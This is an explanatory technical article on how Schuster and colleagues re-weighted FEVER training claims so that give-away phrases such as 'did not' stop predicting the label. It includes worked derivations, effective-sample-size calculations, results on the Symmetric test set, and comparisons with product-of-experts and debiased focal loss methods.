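# Re-weighting Training Samples to Remove Spurious Correlations Between Phrases and Labels

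## Phrases that give away the label

In many datasets, certain phrases predict the label even though they shouldn't determine it. A text classifier that learns these phrases can score well while ignoring the rest of its input. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) noticed this problem in automated fact-checking, where a claim containing "did not" was very likely to be labeled false, regardless of the evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, they proposed re-weighting, which gives each training example its own weight so that examples that run against the pattern count for more.

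### Classifiers, loss and fine-tuning

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, or positive or negative for a review. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that the usual way to build one is supervised learning. People label a collection of texts by hand, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The builders then test the model on labelled texts not used in training.

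Most classifiers produce a probability for every possible label. To improve them, the algorithm needs a single number for how wrong each output is, called the loss. The standard choice is cross-entropy:

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the text, y is its correct label, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives that label. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a film review to which a model assigns a probability of 0.70 for "positive" and 0.30 for "negative". The loss is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training uses gradient descent to lower the average loss over all the training examples. The algorithm finds the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest, then moves them a small step in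 the opposite direction.

The training loss is a plain average, so every example counts equally, and a pattern that recurs in thousands of examples contributes to the parameter updates thousands of times. The loss on each example depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct label, not on how it computes that probability. A fact-checking model that assigns 0.9 to the correct label has a loss of about 0.11, whether it compares the claim with the evidence or relies on the phrase "did not" in the claim.

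Few researchers now train such a model from scratch. They start from one that has already learned general patterns of language, and the best known of these in work on give-away phrases is BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, mainly by hiding 15% of the word pieces and having the model predict them. This stage, called pre-training, needs no labels. In the next stage, fine-tuning, they add one output layer for the task and continue training all the parameters on labelled examples. To classify a pair of texts, such as a claim and its evidence, researchers join the two with a separator between them. They can therefore easily leave out the second text to test whether the model needs it.

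### How FEVER came to be full of negations

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built the FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) dataset from the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. Each of its 185,445 claims has one of three labels. SUPPORTS means that Wikipedia backs the claim, REFUTES means that Wikipedia contradicts it, and NOT ENOUGH INFO covers the rest. For SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims, the dataset also records the sentences that serve as evidence. The claim that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life is a REFUTES case because his page places him in a Los Angeles street gang. The guidelines favoured NOT ENOUGH INFO for "Shakira is Canadian" because her page calls her a Colombian singer, but people can hold two citizenships.

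To get both true and false claims, Thorne and colleagues had annotators write short factual claims that followed from a Wikipedia sentence. The annotators then altered each claim in up to six ways: rephrasing it, negating it, replacing part of it with something similar, replacing part of it with something dissimilar, making it more specific, or making it more general. For example, negating "Barack Obama toured the UK" gives "Obama has never been to the UK before", and replacing part of it with something similar gives "Barack Obama visited France". In a separate stage, annotators who did not know the source sentence looked for evidence and chose the label.

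The correlation arises because the original claims were true according to Wikipedia, and negating a true claim yields a false one. The procedure did not produce a comparable number of true claims with negations. Thorne and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so the designers changed the interface to highlight alterations that contained the word, to discourage its use. Negations were still common, even though the annotators were a trained team of 50 and not anonymous crowd workers.

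### A classifier that sees only the claim

If the label depends on the evidence, a model given only the claim should do little better than chance. Schuster and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT on FEVER claims without the evidence. They measured accuracy on the held-out development set, which has 6,666 claims for each of the three labels, so always giving the same answer scores 33.3%.

| Model | Reads the evidence? | Accuracy (%) |
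|---|---|---|
| Always the same label | no | 33.3 |
| InferSent, random word vectors | no | 54.1 |
| InferSent, GloVe word vectors | no | 57.3 |
| BERT | no | 61.7 |
| Decomposable attention | yes | 52.1 |
| NSMN | yes | 69.7 |

NSMN led the FEVER shared task, a public competition on the dataset. Without any evidence, claim-only BERT came within 8 points of NSMN and achieved over three quarters of NSMN's gain over guessing. It also beat the decomposable attention model, the better of the two models that Thorne and colleagues had tried, by almost 10 points.

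That last comparison makes the claim-only model look somewhat better than it is. The 52.1% matches what Thorne and colleagues reported for a full pipeline, which had to find its own evidence and often failed. With the correct evidence supplied, the same kind of model reached 80.8%, so evidence is useful when a system has it. The claim-only model's 61.7% still needs a separate explanation, because that model retrieves nothing.

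One innocent explanation is that BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia, might use world knowledge to recognise a false claim about Obama, for example. To check this, Schuster and colleagues used InferSent, an older sentence classifier that represents each word as a list of numbers called a word vector. They trained one version with GloVe vectors, which are learned from a large body of text and so contain some world knowledge, and another with random vectors. The random version scored 3.2 points lower but was still more than 20 points above the baseline, so Schuster and colleagues conjectured that world knowledge was not the main reason for the result.

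The control is good but incomplete. A model with random vectors can still learn facts from the training claims, although Thorne and colleagues limited this by keeping all claims from the same Wikipedia page in the same part of the dataset. It also doesn't show how much of BERT's performance comes from knowledge gained in pretraining. BERT's lead of 4.4 points over the better InferSent model could come from that knowledge or from BERT being a stronger model.

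### Finding the phrases

Schuster and colleagues searched the claims for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that appear with one label more often than they should. They found bigrams, or two-word runs, the easiest to interpret.

The obvious measure is the conditional probability p(l | w), the share of a phrase w's occurrences that fall in claims with label l. As a ranking it works badly, because rare phrases dominate it. A bigram that occurs once in the whole dataset has a conditional probability of 1 for whatever label its one claim happens to carry. It beats "did not" in the ranking, and yet a classifier that learned it would gain next to nothing. Schuster and colleagues therefore used local mutual information (LMI):

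LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

The logarithm compares how often the label accompanies the phrase with how often the label occurs overall. It is zero when the phrase carries no information about the label. The factor in front of the logarithm, p(w, l), is the fraction of all n-gram occurrences in the dataset that are this phrase in a claim with this label. It gives rare phrases less weight.

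A hypothetical dataset has a million bigram occurrences, a fifth of them in REFUTES claims. A bigram that occurs once, in a REFUTES claim, has an LMI of 0.000001 × log(1/0.2), or 1.6 millionths. A bigram that occurs 1,000 times, 830 of them in REFUTES claims, has an LMI of 0.00083 × log(0.83/0.2), or about 1,180 millionths. The second bigram's LMI is over 700 times as high, although its conditional probability is lower (0.83 rather than 1).

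These are some of the top-ranked bigrams in FEVER's training claims, with LMI in millionths:

| Bigram | Label | LMI, training | p(l \| w), training | p(l \| w), development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | REFUTES | 1478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | REFUTES | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| refused to | REFUTES | 638 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| at least | SUPPORTS | 256 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| worked with | NOT ENOUGH INFO | 221 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

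The probabilities need to be compared with how common each label is. Only about 20% of the training claims are REFUTES, so 0.83 for "did not" is about four times the ordinary rate. SUPPORTS makes up 55% of the training claims, so "at least", at 0.72, is a much weaker clue. Its probability falls to 0.48 in the development set mostly because the labels there are balanced, with SUPPORTS accounting for only a third of the claims.

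Five of the top ten bigrams on the REFUTES list, among them "failed to" and "unable to", negate a claim without using the word "not". Perhaps the highlighted "not" in the interface did lead annotators to use other negations instead.

Give-away phrases are n-grams that predict the label in a dataset although they should not settle it by themselves. The correlation between such a phrase and its label is called spurious because it holds in the training data but is not a reason for the label. Which correlations count as spurious is debatable. *Competency Problems* (2021) makes the strict assumption that no single word should carry any information about the label in a language-understanding task, so every such correlation is spurious. That is a demanding standard for film reviews, since "awful" does seem to be some reason to call a review negative. It is easier to accept for fact verification,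 because whether a claim containing "did not" is right depends on what the person did, which the evidence has to show.

### Why the usual test does not reveal the problem

Researchers normally test a classifier in-domain, on examples drawn the same way as the training data. FEVER's development claims came from the same annotation process as its training claims and are phrased in the same ways. Separating the Wikipedia pages keeps topics from leaking between the parts of the dataset, but it does not change how people negate a sentence. As the table shows, "did not", "yet to" and "refused to" predict REFUTES even more reliably in the development set than in training. Relying on these phrases therefore lowers a model's training loss and raises its test score.

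Schuster and colleagues found that, for the 50 to 100 bigrams most characteristic of REFUTES and of SUPPORTS, the conditional probabilities in the training and development sets correlate at between 0.5 and 0.8. The correlation drops off at around rank 400. They also found that 34.3% of REFUTES claims, 32.8% of SUPPORTS claims and 16.2% of NOT ENOUGH INFO claims in the development set contain at least one of the 1,000 top-ranked training bigrams for their own label, so a model could use the shortcut on them. To test models without these cues, they built the Symmetric test set, in which every claim appears equally often with each label. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), two of FEVER's creators, later used this test set in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* and accepted that some FEVER labels can be predicted without evidence.

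Claims in newer fact-checking datasets can also give away the label. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested claim-only classifiers on four of these datasets using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights every label equally. The classifiers beat random guessing by 6.5 points on SciFact, whose claims experts wrote, and by 26.7 on ClimateCheck, which collects claims from social media. This kind of test does not identify the phrases responsible, so it is weaker evidence than the bigram tables for FEVER.

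The discovery is older than the work on FEVER. In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) found that a model which saw only the hypothesis beat the majority baseline on six of ten datasets, with 69% accuracy against 34% on the large SNLI dataset. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reported 67% on SNLI and traced part of this accuracy to crowd workers who wrote contradictions with words like "nobody" and "never". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same weakness in examples that language models wrote, so replacing the crowd workers with machines does not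 solve the problem.

Gururangan and colleagues also considered deleting the examples that a hypothesis-only model gets right. But if every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains mostly under the other two labels and becomes a new clue, so they thought it might be better to keep such words and balance them across the labels.

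## How the weights are computed and what they do to the loss

Schuster and colleagues re-weighted FEVER's existing claims so that a true claim containing "did not" counts as much as several ordinary ones. Writing new claims until the phrase appears equally often with each label would also balance it, but they considered this too expensive for a whole training set.

### The three equations

Each training example i gets a non-negative balancing weight αᵢ, and its loss is multiplied by 1 + αᵢ. An example with αᵢ = 0 is weighted as in ordinary training.

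The bias of a phrase w toward a label l is the share of the phrase's total weight that falls on claims with that label:

b(w, l) = (sum of 1 + αᵢ over claims that contain w and have label l) / (sum of 1 + αᵢ over all claims that contain w)

When every α is zero, the bias equals the conditional probability p(l | w) from the bigram table, so it starts at 0.83 for "did not" and REFUTES. Raising α on a SUPPORTS claim that contains "did not" lowers this bias.

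The best weights are the ones that minimise this objective:

Σ_w max_l b(w, l) + λ‖α‖

The sum adds up only the largest bias of each phrase. A phrase's biases add up to 1, so with three labels the largest is at least 1/3, and it is exactly 1/3 only when all three are equal. Minimising the largest bias therefore evens out the labels. The other term penalises large weights. In it, ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared α values, and the constant λ sets how severe the penalty is.

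Training then minimises the weighted loss:

Σᵢ (1 + αᵢ) · L(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Schuster and colleagues solve for the weights once, before training begins. The calculation uses only the words of the claims and their labels, not the evidence or the classifier, so the same weights can be used with any model whose training loss is a sum over examples. They compare this with a method by Jiang and Nachum, who also learn a weight for each example, but to correct for biased labelling. In FEVER, by contrast, the label on a negated claim is usually right, and the bias comes from which claims people wrote.

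*Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020), which applies the method to tweets, also computes α in a preparatory step and then multiplies each example's cross-entropy by 1 + α. It states that the phrases are bigrams, and it assigns weights to both the training and validation tweets.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only two labels and 100 training claims contain "did not", 80 of them labeled REFUTES and 20 labeled SUPPORTS. The bias toward REFUTES is 0.8. Setting α = 3 on each of the 20 SUPPORTS claims makes each one count four times, for a total weight of 80. Both labels now have the same total weight, so the bias is 0.5.

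The simplest model that could exploit the phrase has a single parameter s, the log-odds it assigns to REFUTES when it sees "did not". Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of REFUTES divided by the probability of SUPPORTS, so s = 0 means an even chance. If p is the probability of REFUTES that corresponds to s, the total loss on the 100 claims before re-weighting is

−80 log p − 20 log(1 − p)

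and its slope with respect to s is 100p − 80. The slope is zero at p = 0.8, so the best value of s is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or 1.39. A model that starts at s = 0 has a slope of −30, and gradient descent raises s until it gets there.

After re-weighting, the loss is

−80 log p − 80 log(1 − p)

and the slope is 160p − 80. This is zero at p = 0.5, where s = 0. A model that starts from an even chance stays there, because the phrase no longer moves the prediction in either direction.

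Before re-weighting, a model that learned s = 1.39 would reduce its average loss on these claims from 0.69 to 0.50. After re-weighting, the same value of s gives an average loss of 0.92, which is worse than ignoring the phrase. A model that uses the evidence to give each correct label a probability close to 1 has a loss close to zero under either set of weights, so using the evidence is now the better way to reduce the loss on these claims.

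That derivation holds for a model with one parameter and one phrase. BERT has over a hundred million parameters and can respond to combinations of words, so it may not behave the same way.

### The price in effective sample size

Re-weighting adds no new claims. In the example, 20 SUPPORTS claims now supply half the total weight, and any oddity in them (an unusual topic or a wrong label) also counts four times.

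Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they give extra weight to a group that is underrepresented in their sample. They measure it with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information as the weighted set. The usual formula, which the blog Healthcare Economist credits to the statistician Leslie Kish, divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here the weights add up to 80 × 1 + 20 × 4 = 160, and their squares to 80 × 1 + 20 × 16 = 400, so the 100 claims carry about as much information as 160²/400 = 64 equally weighted ones.

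*Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide for users of the statistics language R, presents Kish's result in another form. Weighting shrinks the effective sample size by a factor of 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the mean is 1.6, which gives a factor of 1.56 and again 64 claims. The factor depends only on how unequal the weights are relative to their mean, so multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change it.

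Kish's formula concerns averages in surveys, so it is only a rough guide for a neural network, but it shows how quickly the effective sample size shrinks as the original labels become more imbalanced. If a phrase has two labels and re-weighting balances them exactly, the effective sample size is 4p(1 − p) times the number of claims, where p is the original share of the more common label. For 100 claims, the effective sample size is 19 if the labels split 95 to 5, and about 4 if they split 99 to 1.

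Real datasets contain cases this extreme. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) counted 2,368 examples with the word "nobody" and the label "contradiction" in the training set of SNLI, a large language-inference dataset, and only 13 with "nobody" and any other label. To bring contradiction down to a third of the total weight for these examples, each of the 13 would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction example. All 2,381 examples would then be equivalent to at most 29 equally weighted ones.

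### Claims that contain more than one phrase

Computing the weights requires an optimiser because a claim contains many phrases, and it can be a counterexample for one of them and a typical case for another. If every claim contained only one phrase and there were two labels, the weight for the rarer label's claims would be the ratio of the two counts, as in 80/20 = 4.

Suppose that "at least" also appears in 100 claims, 80 labeled SUPPORTS and 20 labeled REFUTES, and that 10 SUPPORTS claims contain both phrases (e.g., "The bridge did not open for at least a decade"). Giving these ten claims more weight would help balance the labels for "did not" but worsen the imbalance for "at least", where SUPPORTS already dominates.

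| Claims | Number | Weight from a formula per phrase | Weight from the joint solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTES, with "did not" | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| SUPPORTS, with "did not" only | 10 | 4 | 5.8 |
| SUPPORTS, with both phrases | 10 | 4 | 2.2 |
| SUPPORTS, with "at least" only | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| REFUTES, with "at least" | 20 | 4 | 4.6 |

Applying the ratio to each phrase separately balances "did not" but leaves "at least" with 110 for SUPPORTS against 80 for REFUTES, a SUPPORTS share of 0.58. The joint solution balances both exactly, at 80 against 80 for "did not" and 92 against 92 for "at least". To do this, it shifts weight from the ten shared claims to the ten that contain only "did not". Other sets of weights would also balance both phrases; the table shows the set with the smallest ‖α‖.

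An optimiser can find such a solution by adding up each weight's effects on the bias of every phrase in its claim. Let l be a phrase's dominant label, b its bias toward l, and W the total weight of the claims that contain it. Increasing the α of one of these claims changes b at a rate of −b/W if the claim has a different label, and (1 − b)/W if it has label l. At the start of the example, raising the weight of a SUPPORTS claim that contains only "did not" changes the total bias at a rate of −0.8/100, or −0.008. For a SUPPORTS claim with both phrases, the rate is −0.008 + 0.002, or −0.006, so raising its weight reduces the total bias less.

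With thousands of phrases, exact balance may be out of reach. Serrano and colleagues worked on a problem of almost the same form, using every word that appeared at least 100 times in the training data. They minimised the squared gaps between each label's share and an equal share, where Schuster and colleagues minimise the largest share. They then measured the average gap between the label shares for each word and those of the whole dataset:

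| Dataset | Task | Words | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | language inference | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| MNLI | language inference | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 |
| QNLI | does a sentence answer a question? | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 |
| QQP | are two questions duplicates? | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 |

SNLI has 549,367 training examples, which gives about 140 adjustable weights per word, but its average gap still fell by less than a third. On MNLI, which started with little imbalance, the gap grew. Serrano and colleagues point out that shifting weight to help one set of words can hurt another.

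### What lambda trades off

A large λ keeps the weights close to 1 but leaves some of the bias in place, while a small λ removes as much bias as possible, even if the weights become uneven.

In the single-phrase example, if each of the 20 SUPPORTS claims has the same balancing weight a, the bias toward REFUTES is 80/(100 + 20a) and the penalty is λ times a√20. When λ is below about 0.014, the best a is 3, which fully balances the phrase. When λ is above about 0.036, the best a is zero, and re-weighting has no effect. Between these values, the best a trades some remaining bias for a smaller penalty. For example, λ = 0.02 gives a = 1.7, which lowers the bias from 0.8 to 0.6.

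Schuster and colleagues do not give their value of λ in the paper, but their released script for computing the weights, *ngram_bias.py*, sets it to 10⁻¹⁰, which is effectively zero. The penalty can therefore do little to limit extreme weights, or even to favour the smallest of several sets of weights that balance the phrases equally well. The set the script finds probably depends on where it starts and when it stops.

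The script runs Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for 2,000 steps with a default step size of 1. After every step it resets any negative α to zero. It is not guaranteed to find the best solution, because a sum of ratios like the one in the objective can have several local minima.

The code also differs from the paper's equation in summing over the top N entries of a ranked list rather than the whole vocabulary of n-grams in the claims. The file defines neither N nor the function that calculates each phrase's bias, so the phrase length is unclear from it. The script passes that function a threshold of 0.3 for every phrase. This is just below 1/3, the lowest possible value for the largest of three shares, and may be the point below which a label's share is ignored.

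### The check on FEVER

Schuster and colleagues checked whether the weights had worked by recalculating the bigram statistics for REFUTES on the weighted training set. The LMI scores are again in millionths.

| Bigram | Share of REFUTES before | Share of REFUTES after | LMI before | LMI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 0.83 | 0.35 | 1478 | 144 |
| yet to | 0.90 | 0.33 | 721 | 30 |
| refused to | 0.87 | 0.35 | 638 | 55 |
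| to be | 0.50 | 0.30 | 438 | 8 |

The top ten REFUTES bigrams all end up between 0.30 and 0.35, close to the target of one third. Because they rank highest on the list, they are presumably among the phrases that the script balanced directly. The table shows that the optimiser balanced these bigrams as intended, but it does not show what happened to phrases further down the ranking or what a model learns from the weighted data.

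In the slides for their conference talk, Schuster and colleagues give the shares of all three labels for two phrases:

| Phrase | Weighting | SUPPORTS | REFUTES | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | before | 11% | 83% | 6% |
| did not | after | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| at least one | before | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| at least one | after | 37% | 26% | 37% |

We can estimate from these figures how uneven the weights are. For "did not" to reach its new shares, a SUPPORTS claim containing it must count on average about 6 times as much as a REFUTES claim, and a NOT ENOUGH INFO claim about 14 times as much. For "at least one", a REFUTES claim must count about 30 times as much as a SUPPORTS claim. By Kish's formula, 100 claims containing "did not" are then worth at most about 33 equally weighted ones, and 100 claims containing "at least one" at most about 19. Both reductions in effective sample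 size are much larger than in the two-label example.

### What follows from the equations

The paper does not discuss several consequences of this design, but they can be inferred from the equations.

No example's weight falls below 1, although Schuster and colleagues describe the aim as reducing the influence of give-away phrases. A REFUTES claim with "did not" therefore loses influence only relative to the other claims. Serrano and colleagues scale their weights to average exactly 1, so some fall below 1. In the worked example, this would turn the weights of 1 and 4 into 0.625 and 2.5. The ratio and the best-fitting model stay the same, but the total loss is smaller. Under plain gradient descent, scaling up the loss has the same effect as increasing the step size, so someone who adds 1 + α to an existing training program may need to adjust for that.

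The objective also rebalances the labels. It is lowest when every label has an equal share, whatever the make-up of the dataset. FEVER's training set is 55% SUPPORTS, 20% REFUTES and 25% NOT ENOUGH INFO. A phrase that appeared with the labels in those proportions would carry no information about the label. The objective would still penalise its 55% share of SUPPORTS, so the optimiser would raise the weights of REFUTES and NOT ENOUGH INFO claims that contain it.

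The re-weighted LMI scores suggest that the weights also moved the training data closer to the balanced label mix of the development set. LMI is positive only if a label is more common among claims containing a phrase than in the whole dataset. After re-weighting, REFUTES makes up 30% of the claims containing "to be", and its LMI with the phrase is just above zero. If Schuster and colleagues calculated every term of the score on the weighted data, REFUTES must have made up a little under 30% of that data, compared with 20% originally.

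Equal label shares make a phrase uninformative only if the rest of the data is balanced too. If SUPPORTS and REFUTES were the only labels, and the weights balanced "did not" but left all other claims at 73% SUPPORTS, a model would learn log-odds for REFUTES of about −0.99 on an ordinary claim and 0 on a claim with "did not", so the phrase would still raise the log-odds of REFUTES by 0.99. On FEVER the remaining gap is much smaller, because weighting raised the share of REFUTES across the dataset and lowered it among the give-away phrases. Using the dataset's own label shares as the target would avoid the problem, and would be the natural choice for removing the phrases' influence without changing the label mix. Serrano and colleagues note that their method can easily aim for shares other than equal ones.

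No set of weights can balance a phrase that has no counterexamples. If every claim with a certain phrase is REFUTES, the numerator and denominator of the bias formula are equal, so the bias is 1 for any choice of α. The phrase then adds only a constant to the objective, which doesn't affect the optimisation. If a phrase occurs with only two of the three labels, its bias can't fall below 1/2. Serrano and colleagues dropped such words beforehand ("recess" in SNLI, and "gobi" and "weakest" in QQP). Few words were affected because they had already excluded those that appeared fewer than 100 times. Rarer phrases and longer n-grams will more often lack a counterexample.

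The weights do not directly address phrases in the evidence, because the bias formula counts only the words of the claim. There is less reason to expect give-away phrases in FEVER's Wikipedia evidence, since nobody wrote it with a label in mind, but how researchers select the evidence could still leave a clue. The processed training data that Schuster, Shah and colleagues released with their code contains only claims that a single sentence can settle. For NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, which have no recorded evidence, they took sentences from the retrieval component of NSMN, the shared-task winner. If those sentences differ in style or subject from the ones annotators chose for the other two labels, a model could learn to recognise NOT ENOUGH INFO from the evidence alone, which weights based on the claims are not designed to prevent.

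## The first test: fact verification on FEVER

Re-weighting left "did not" and the other top REFUTES bigrams spread almost evenly over FEVER's three labels. This doesn't show whether a model trained with those weights makes more use of the evidence. Accuracy on FEVER's development set is a poor measure of that, because the same phrases predict the labels there too. Schuster and colleagues therefore wrote a new test set in which the phrases don't help predict the labels.

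### The Symmetric test set

They started from a claim and its evidence in FEVER. They then wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that stand in the same relation to each other but express a contrary fact. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs. One group of four began with a false claim about the basketball player Magic Johnson (the evidence is shortened here):

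| Claim | Evidence | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | 13 seasons as the Lakers' point guard | REFUTES | FEVER |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | played only for the Giants | REFUTES | new |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | played only for the Giants | SUPPORTS | crossed |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | 13 seasons as the Lakers' point guard | SUPPORTS | crossed |

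Each claim appears once with each label. A model that reads only the claim gives the same answer both times, so it is right once and wrong once. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, or lower if it sometimes answers NOT ENOUGH INFO, which is never correct in this set. The same is true of a model that reads only the evidence.

Because the evidence is invented, a model that answers from what it learned about Johnson's career in pre-training will also get the pairs with the Giants wrong. Schuster and colleagues wanted this, because the right verdict can change with the evidence. Their example is the claim that the tennis player Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until July 2019. However, a model can then score low because it relies on give-away phrases or because it relies on remembered facts, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

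The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals (99 SUPPORTS and 140 REFUTES). Two annotators labelled a random 285 pairs, agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases, and reported typos or small grammatical errors in 2%. Schuster and colleagues picked the originals at random from the cases that NSMN had classified correctly, so any drop in NSMN's score on the new pairs is a drop from 100% on the originals.

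The published accuracies are for the "generated" pairs, apparently the three new ones in each group, or 717 in all. Leaving out the originals changes what a claim-only model would score, because the new claim appears with both labels but the original claim appears only with the opposite of its FEVER label. If a claim-only model gets a share a of the originals right, it gets (2 − a)/3 of the generated pairs right. It would score 33% if its shortcut worked on every original and 67% if it had learned the exact reverse of the shortcut. It would score 50% only if it got half the originals right.

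### What re-weighting did to accuracy

Schuster and colleagues trained BERT and ESIM, an older network that NSMN builds on, with and without the weights. On the development set, they counted only SUPPORTS and REFUTES cases, so the scores are higher than those for all three labels. The last row comes from a later rerun they published with their code. It gives averages over five random seeds, which are numbers that determine things like the order of the training examples.

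| Model | Generated pairs, ordinary | Generated pairs, re-weighted | Development set, ordinary | Development set, re-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 58.7 | – | 81.8 | – |
| ESIM | 55.9 | 59.3 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| BERT | 58.3 | 61.6 | 86.2 | 84.6 |
| BERT, five seeds | 57.46 | 61.62 | 85.85 | 85.95 |

All three ordinary models lose more than 20 points on the generated pairs. These pairs use only vocabulary that already occurs in FEVER, so unfamiliar words do not explain the drop.

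In the original results, re-weighting seems to involve a trade-off, since BERT gains 3.3 points on the generated pairs but loses 1.6 on the development set. Schuster and colleagues gave a plausible explanation for the loss. The shortcut works on the development set, so a model that relies on it less gets some answers wrong that it would otherwise get right.

For BERT, the rerun removes most of the evidence for that trade-off. The gain on the generated pairs rises to 4.16 points, and the loss on the development set becomes a gain of 0.10. The Schuster and colleagues code page gives standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.2 points for the two averages on the generated pairs, so the standard error of the gain is about 0.9 points. Differences between seeds are therefore unlikely to explain the gain. On the development set, both standard deviations are 0.5 and the standard error is about 0.3, so these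 runs are compatible with a true loss of half a point, but not with one of 1.6.

It is less obvious why BERT loses no accuracy on the development set, where the shortcut helps. Once training rewards using the evidence, BERT may be able to get most of those cases right without the shortcut. Or the weights may have moved the training data closer to the development set's balanced mix of labels, which would help there and could hide a small loss. The rerun also used a newer version of the software, so the two sets of BERT results differ in more than their seeds. The method's inventors did this rerun themselves, but the team behind CrossAug, a method that writes new training examples, has independently rerun re-weighting.

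Re-weighting lowered ESIM's accuracy by 4.8 points on the development set and raised it by 3.4 on the generated pairs, and the published rerun covers only BERT. ESIM had pre-trained word vectors but far less pre-training than BERT, so the smaller effective sample size may have hurt it more. There is still some evidence that re-weighting lowers accuracy for ESIM, but very little for BERT.

The gain from re-weighting is perhaps surprisingly small. In the five-seed rerun, ordinary BERT scored 28.4 points lower on the generated pairs than on the development set. Re-weighting removed nearly all of the imbalance in the top bigrams, but it only cut that gap to 24.3 points, a reduction of about a seventh. Either BERT still learned the shortcut from word combinations that the weights did not balance, or most of the gap has another source, such as remembered facts that contradict the invented evidence.

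### Letting a second model find the shortcut

Counting phrases finds only patterns that appear as phrases. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) replaces the counts with a bias-only model, a classifier deliberately limited so that it can solve an example only by using a shortcut. For FEVER, this model is given only the claim, without the evidence. If it assigns a high probability to the correct label, the label can be predicted from the claim alone, and the main model should learn less from that example.

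They train the two models together, but the bias-only model's own loss does not update the parameters the models share. They discard the bias-only model after training. The user still has to know where the shortcut is (here, in the claim), but does not have to list the phrases.

Their first method is a product of experts. Let p_B(k) be the probability that the bias-only model gives to label k, and p_M(k) the probability from the main model, which reads both texts. The combined probability is

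p_C(k) = p_B(k) · p_M(k) / Σⱼ p_B(j) · p_M(j)

and the main model's parameters are adjusted to minimise −log p_C(y), where y is the correct label. When the bias-only model is already confident and right, p_C(y) is close to 1 whatever the main model does, so there is little left to learn. When the bias-only model spreads its probability evenly, p_C equals p_M and training proceeds as usual.

The weighting is implicit, but the slope of the loss reveals it. In ordinary training, the slope with respect to the main model's score for the correct label is −(1 − p_M(y)). In a product of experts it is −(1 − p_C(y)). The ratio of the two acts as the example's weight. With two labels, it works out as

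(1 − b) / (b·m + (1 − b)(1 − m))

where b and m are the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model give to the correct label. With three labels, a single number no longer describes the change, because the slopes for the two wrong labels change by different factors. The updates push hardest against the wrong label that the shortcut favours.

Their second method, debiased focal loss, weights the examples openly. The loss on each one is

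−(1 − p_B(y))^γ · log p_M(y)

(the published formula omits the minus sign). The exponent γ sets how steeply the weight falls as the bias-only model becomes more confident in the correct label. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2 throughout and did not tune it. These are the resulting weights in a two-label task:

| Bias-only probability for the correct label | Product of experts, main model at 0.5 | Product of experts, main model at 0.9 | Debiased focal loss |
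|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 5.00 | 0.81 |

Schuster's weights are fixed before training and are always at least 1. Debiased focal loss uses weights that never exceed 1 and change as the bias-only model trains. In a product of experts, the weights also depend on the main model, so a claim's weight can rise or fall during training.

In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 claims with "did not" are REFUTES and 20 are SUPPORTS. Suppose the bias-only model has learned to give REFUTES a probability of 0.8 on all of them, which is log-odds of 1.39. A product of experts adds the log-odds of the two models. The total that best fits these claims is 1.39, which the bias-only model already supplies, so the main model's best contribution is zero, the same result that Schuster's weights produce.

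Debiased focal loss with γ = 2 gives each REFUTES claim a weight of 0.2², or 0.04, and each SUPPORTS claim 0.8², or 0.64. The total weights are then 3.2 for REFUTES and 12.8 for SUPPORTS. A main model that had only this phrase would learn that "did not" predicts SUPPORTS with a probability of 0.8, the reverse of the original shortcut. With γ = 1, the totals would be equal, at 16 each. Real models also have the evidence, so the overcorrection may be weaker in practice, but the formula does not prevent it.

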